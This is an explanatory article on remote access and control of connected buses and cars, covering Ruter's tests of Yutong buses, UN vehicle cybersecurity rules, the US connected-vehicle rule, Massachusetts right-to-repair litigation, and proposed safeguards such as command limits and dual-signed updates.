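In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding area, tested two buses to find out what a manufacturer could do remotely. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Bus-News reports that the project, called "Lion Cage", took place in a mountain facility at Sandvika. The rock blocked radio signals, so engineers could study the buses' communications without outside interference. A Newsday photograph shows one of the tests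 on 14 August.

Ruter examined surveillance as well as control and found that the buses' cameras were not connected to the internet, according to EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025).

According to ScandAsia, changing the VDL bus's software requires a physical connection, while the Yutong bus can receive updates and diagnostics through a mobile network. Ruter concluded that Yutong had access to the bus's control systems for those purposes. "In theory, this could be exploited to affect the bus," it said, as quoted by Fortune (2025).

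Ruter inferred from the access it found that Yutong could stop a bus remotely. It didn't report that anyone had done so, and possible access is not evidence that Yutong or the Chinese government has ever used it. Each bus had a driver on board, and Ruter didn't claim that anyone could steer it from China. Some reports went further than Ruter did. Fortune said in its opening sentence that the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely. RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from Singapore, said Ruter had concluded that the buses posed a national security risk.

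Yutong called remote control technically impossible. Its connection has no physical link to steering, propulsion or braking, according to Briefly's trade press digest, *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* adds that the company updates only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions, and only with the operator's explicit approval. Yutong says it stores its EU vehicle data in Frankfurt.

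Yutong and Ruter disagree less than it seems, because a company that cannot steer a bus could still make it unusable, for example by changing software the bus needs to start. Yutong's promise to ask for approval is useful, but an operator that cannot inspect an update still relies on the manufacturer when approving it. The location of the servers matters mainly for privacy and does little to prevent outside control, because someone in another country could have permission to use a server in Frankfurt.

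Ruter could isolate the bus from outside contact and check updates before they took effect because the bus's critical systems were not closely integrated, according to Briefly's *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests*. Ruter also reported weaknesses in the update platform, which have since been fixed. A robotaxi would be harder to isolate, because its driving software needs updates and its remote staff need a connection.

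Ruter then announced stricter security requirements and more protection against hacking. Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests* describes the wider concern as the risks of remote updates in modern buses, not a fault in one brand. Particle.news' *Oslo Probe Finds Remote Access on Chinese E-Buses, Triggering Fixes and Reviews*, a brief news summary, says the measures include delaying and inspecting updates, local firewalls and tougher purchasing rules. It reports that Norway has about 850 Yutong buses.

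A technician who needed half an hour per bus would take 425 hours to change the software in all 850 buses by hand. A remote update could reach them in a night. That speed would be valuable if the buses had a dangerous fault, but it also makes a malicious update worrying.

### What the UN regulations require

Two UN regulations deal with these risks, and the EU has generally applied both to new cars, vans, lorries and buses since July 2024. Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, requires a manufacturer to manage security risks, including those from suppliers, from a vehicle's design until after its sale. An approval authority assesses the manufacturer's system for managing these risks and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer must identify the risks, protect against them and test the protections. It must also watch for attacks and report to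 the authority at least once a year.

Regulation 156 covers software updates. Before releasing one, the manufacturer must check whether it affects anything the authority approved, and get the approval extended if necessary. It must protect the update from tampering and keep a record of which software each vehicle should have. For over-the-air updates, the vehicle needs enough power to finish the installation. If the installation fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. If installing the update on the road could be unsafe, the manufacturer must make sure nobody can drive the vehicle during installation.

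The manufacturer must also tell the user beforehand what an update is for and what it changes, and afterwards whether it worked. Regulation 156 gives owners some protection against botched updates, but no general right to refuse an update.

Neither regulation would prohibit the access Ruter found, since Regulation 156 assumes that manufacturers will update vehicles remotely. Regulation 155 makes the manufacturer responsible for keeping attackers out, which is sensible protection against criminals but less reassuring to a buyer who is worried about the manufacturer itself, or about a government that could give it orders.

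The United States doesn't use these regulations. NHTSA has published cybersecurity guidance for manufacturers, but the guidance is voluntary.

### Who may sell connected cars in the United States

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts cars according to who made their technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China or Russia could compel companies to share data or allow remote access to cars in the United States. Because this argument is about what could happen, the department didn't need to show that anyone had misused a car.

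The rule covers vehicle connectivity systems (VCS) and ADS. A VCS is the equipment that lets a car communicate by radio, such as its cellular or Bluetooth connection. The rule defines an ADS much as SAE does, so Level 2 driver assistance doesn't count as one. The rule restricts both software and hardware for a VCS, but only software for an ADS. A Chinese-made sensor that feeds an American ADS is therefore not covered unless it is part of the car's connectivity system.

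| Start | What the rule prohibits |
|---|---|
| Model year 2027 | Importing or selling cars with VCS or ADS software from companies linked to China or Russia |
| Model year 2027 | Sales of new connected cars by manufacturers linked to China or Russia, even if they build the cars in the United States |
| Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year | Importing VCS hardware from companies linked to China or Russia |

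A company counts as linked if it is owned or controlled by either country, or subject to its jurisdiction or direction. Importers and manufacturers must declare each year that they comply, according to BIS. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that linked manufacturers also can't offer commercial services in the United States using cars with an ADS, which rules out a robotaxi service run by a Chinese carmaker.

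The rule applies only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). It would not have covered Ruter's buses, and it does not cover heavy driverless trucks, although a compromised truck could do more damage than a compromised car.

The software restrictions now affect cars on sale. *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models* (Ma, 2026) reports that Ford needs permission to keep importing its Lincoln Nautilus because it writes the car's software in the United States but installs it in China. Ma writes for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* but relies on Reuters for these facts. *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that other carmakers have applied too. On 1 December, *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026) still described Ford as having requested authorisation.

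Requiring permission for American software has some justification, because the place of installation matters when whoever installs the software may be able to alter it. A signature check after the car arrives could deal with much of that risk at a lower cost than moving a factory. BIS has eased the rule in other ways, with three general authorisations that let importers do certain things without applying individually, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

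Congress may go further. In July, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026) described proposed ownership thresholds that could affect carmakers based outside China. On 4 December, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries* (Vimal, 2026) reported a bipartisan agreement on a draft bill. The bill, which is not yet law, would add Iran and North Korea to the list of countries, cover production and resale as well as imports and sales, and phase in the bans from January 2027.

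New cars in China with driver assistance will have to support continuous safety monitoring and remote management, according to *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026). This doesn't show that China intends to interfere with cars abroad, and safety regulators elsewhere also value remote monitoring. But a manufacturer that has to build remote management for its home market may well use the same design in its exports, so foreign buyers should ask whether remote management can be switched off.

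Banning suppliers from certain countries reduces the risk that those governments will take control of cars, but it doesn't protect against a criminal who steals an American manufacturer's signing key or an employee who misuses it. The rule and the UN regulations complement each other, so American cars would be safer with both kinds of protection.

### Massachusetts voters ask for the same access

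Others besides manufacturers want to send commands to cars. In November 2020, nearly three-quarters of Massachusetts voters approved a law to give owners and independent garages access to cars' wireless data. The industry had spent $25 million opposing it, according to Senator Warren's office (2023).

The Massachusetts law *An Act to Enhance, Update and Protect the 2013 Motor Vehicle Right* applies to cars from model year 2022 onward that send data wirelessly to a remote server. Manufacturers must equip these cars with a standard, open platform that owners can use through an app. Owners can also give a garage access for the length of a repair or another agreed period. The access covers all data related to repairs and includes sending commands to the car's components if a repair needs them. The clause on commands caused most of the trouble.

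Carmakers sued within weeks. In June 2023, as the state began to enforce the law, NHTSA (2023) told 22 manufacturers that federal safety law overrode it. The agency warned that someone "here or abroad" could use open remote access to interfere with steering, acceleration or braking in many cars at once. The Auto Care Association, which represents the independent repair industry, replied that NHTSA had misread the law, because the platform had to be secure and could be used only with the owner's permission.

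Both raised valid points. The law requires secure communication, so it doesn't let just anyone send commands. But an owner's permission protects the car only if the platform can verify it, and a flaw in a platform shared by all of a manufacturer's models could expose millions of cars.

Ten weeks later, NHTSA (2023) accepted a compromise. A manufacturer could comply with the state law by giving garages access over a short-range connection such as Bluetooth, and federal law would not override that approach. An attacker would then have to get close to each car. In its *Notice of Transmittal of Letter to National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2023), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office agreed that Bluetooth was one way to comply, but said cellular and Wi-Fi connections were also possible.

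The Auto Care Association (2023), a repair industry group, objected that short-range access would not create the level playing field that voters expected. A dealer could still learn about a fault while the car was on the road, but an independent garage would have to wait for the car to arrive. A letter released by Representative Auchincloss's office (2023) also objected that manufacturers would keep remote access while independent garages went without it.

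NHTSA's own letter supports part of this objection. In it, the agency says that it doesn't consider garages or owners necessarily riskier than manufacturers, and that anyone's ability to send commands remotely calls for vigilance. If so, the number of cars a person can send commands to matters more than whether that person works for the manufacturer.

### What the courts have decided

In February 2025, a federal judge rejected the carmakers' case. According to MLex's *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked* (2025), the judge found that the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, had no standing to sue and had not proved that the state law obstructed federal law. Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell* says the decision centred on a limited reading of what the state law requires, so the ruling endorses open remote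 commands less than it might appear to. The Alliance warned that the ruling would create security risks, WBUR (2025) reported, while Secure Repairs' *Statement on Ruling Upholding Massachusetts Auto Right to Repair Law* called the industry's cyber-risk arguments "empty".

The Alliance appealed. At a hearing on 3 February 2026, the judges focused on an awkward way to comply, selling cars with no wireless connection. Subaru and Kia had already disabled the connection in some cars in Massachusetts. According to the law firm Duane Morris, drivers in such cases lost services such as navigation and roadside assistance. NHTSA had warned that disabling connections could also slow the emergency response to a crash and prevent manufacturers from fixing recalled cars remotely. One judge was "troubled" by this result, according to *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law* (Bigelow,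 2026).

The judges suggested mediation, but the state's attorney general declined. *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled by 24 August, and no later ruling is known. The Alliance is also challenging a similar law in Maine, which gives manufacturers until 1 September 2027 to provide the platform. In Congress, a House committee advanced the REPAIR Act in May 2026 but removed its provisions on wireless data.

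### Can a garage read data without sending commands?

Reading a car's data is easiest to separate from controlling the car when the car sends its data to a server and the garage reads it there, because the garage then needs no connection to the car. If the garage queries the car directly, even a request for a fault code is a message to the car. A gateway, a computer between the outside connection and the car's internal network, then has to let such requests through and block commands.

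Besides reading data, a mechanic may have to send the car a command to run a pump as a test or to clear a fault code after a repair. It therefore also matters how far away someone can be when they send a command.

| | From anywhere | Only near the car |
|---|---|---|
| Read data | A garage can diagnose a fault before the car arrives, but a leak could reveal many owners' movements | The owner has to bring the car in, and a data thief has to get close |
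| Send commands | A company can fix many cars quickly, but an attacker could disable many at once | A mechanic can test and calibrate parts, and an attacker can reach few cars |

The best arrangement is probably to let garages read data remotely but send commands only from near a parked car. Independent garages could then compete with dealers on diagnosis, and nobody could use a garage's login to interfere with cars on the road. This arrangement also seems compatible with the Massachusetts law, which requires access to commands but sets no distance for it. The NHTSA compromise is stricter than it needs to be if it keeps garages from reading data remotely, because the agency's main concern was commands.

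This wouldn't work for robotaxi companies, whose staff have to be able to stop a car remotely. The companies could allow only a few kinds of command, but even "stop" is dangerous if someone sends it to a whole fleet at once, as the San Francisco blackout suggests. Limiting how many cars one employee can command would help. If each login could stop only ten cars an hour, an intruder would need 400 logins to stop 4,000 cars within an hour. Real emergencies sometimes require an order to the whole fleet, so the company could allow one if two people approve it.

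Updates are harder to restrict, because the gateway that blocks commands also runs on software, and whoever can update it can change what it blocks. One solution is to require a second signature on each update, from the fleet's operator or an independent laboratory, so that the manufacturer can't change the software alone. Ruter's inspections serve a similar purpose without cryptographic signatures. The second signer would need enough access to the software to judge it, and would have to work quickly when an update fixes a dangerous fault.
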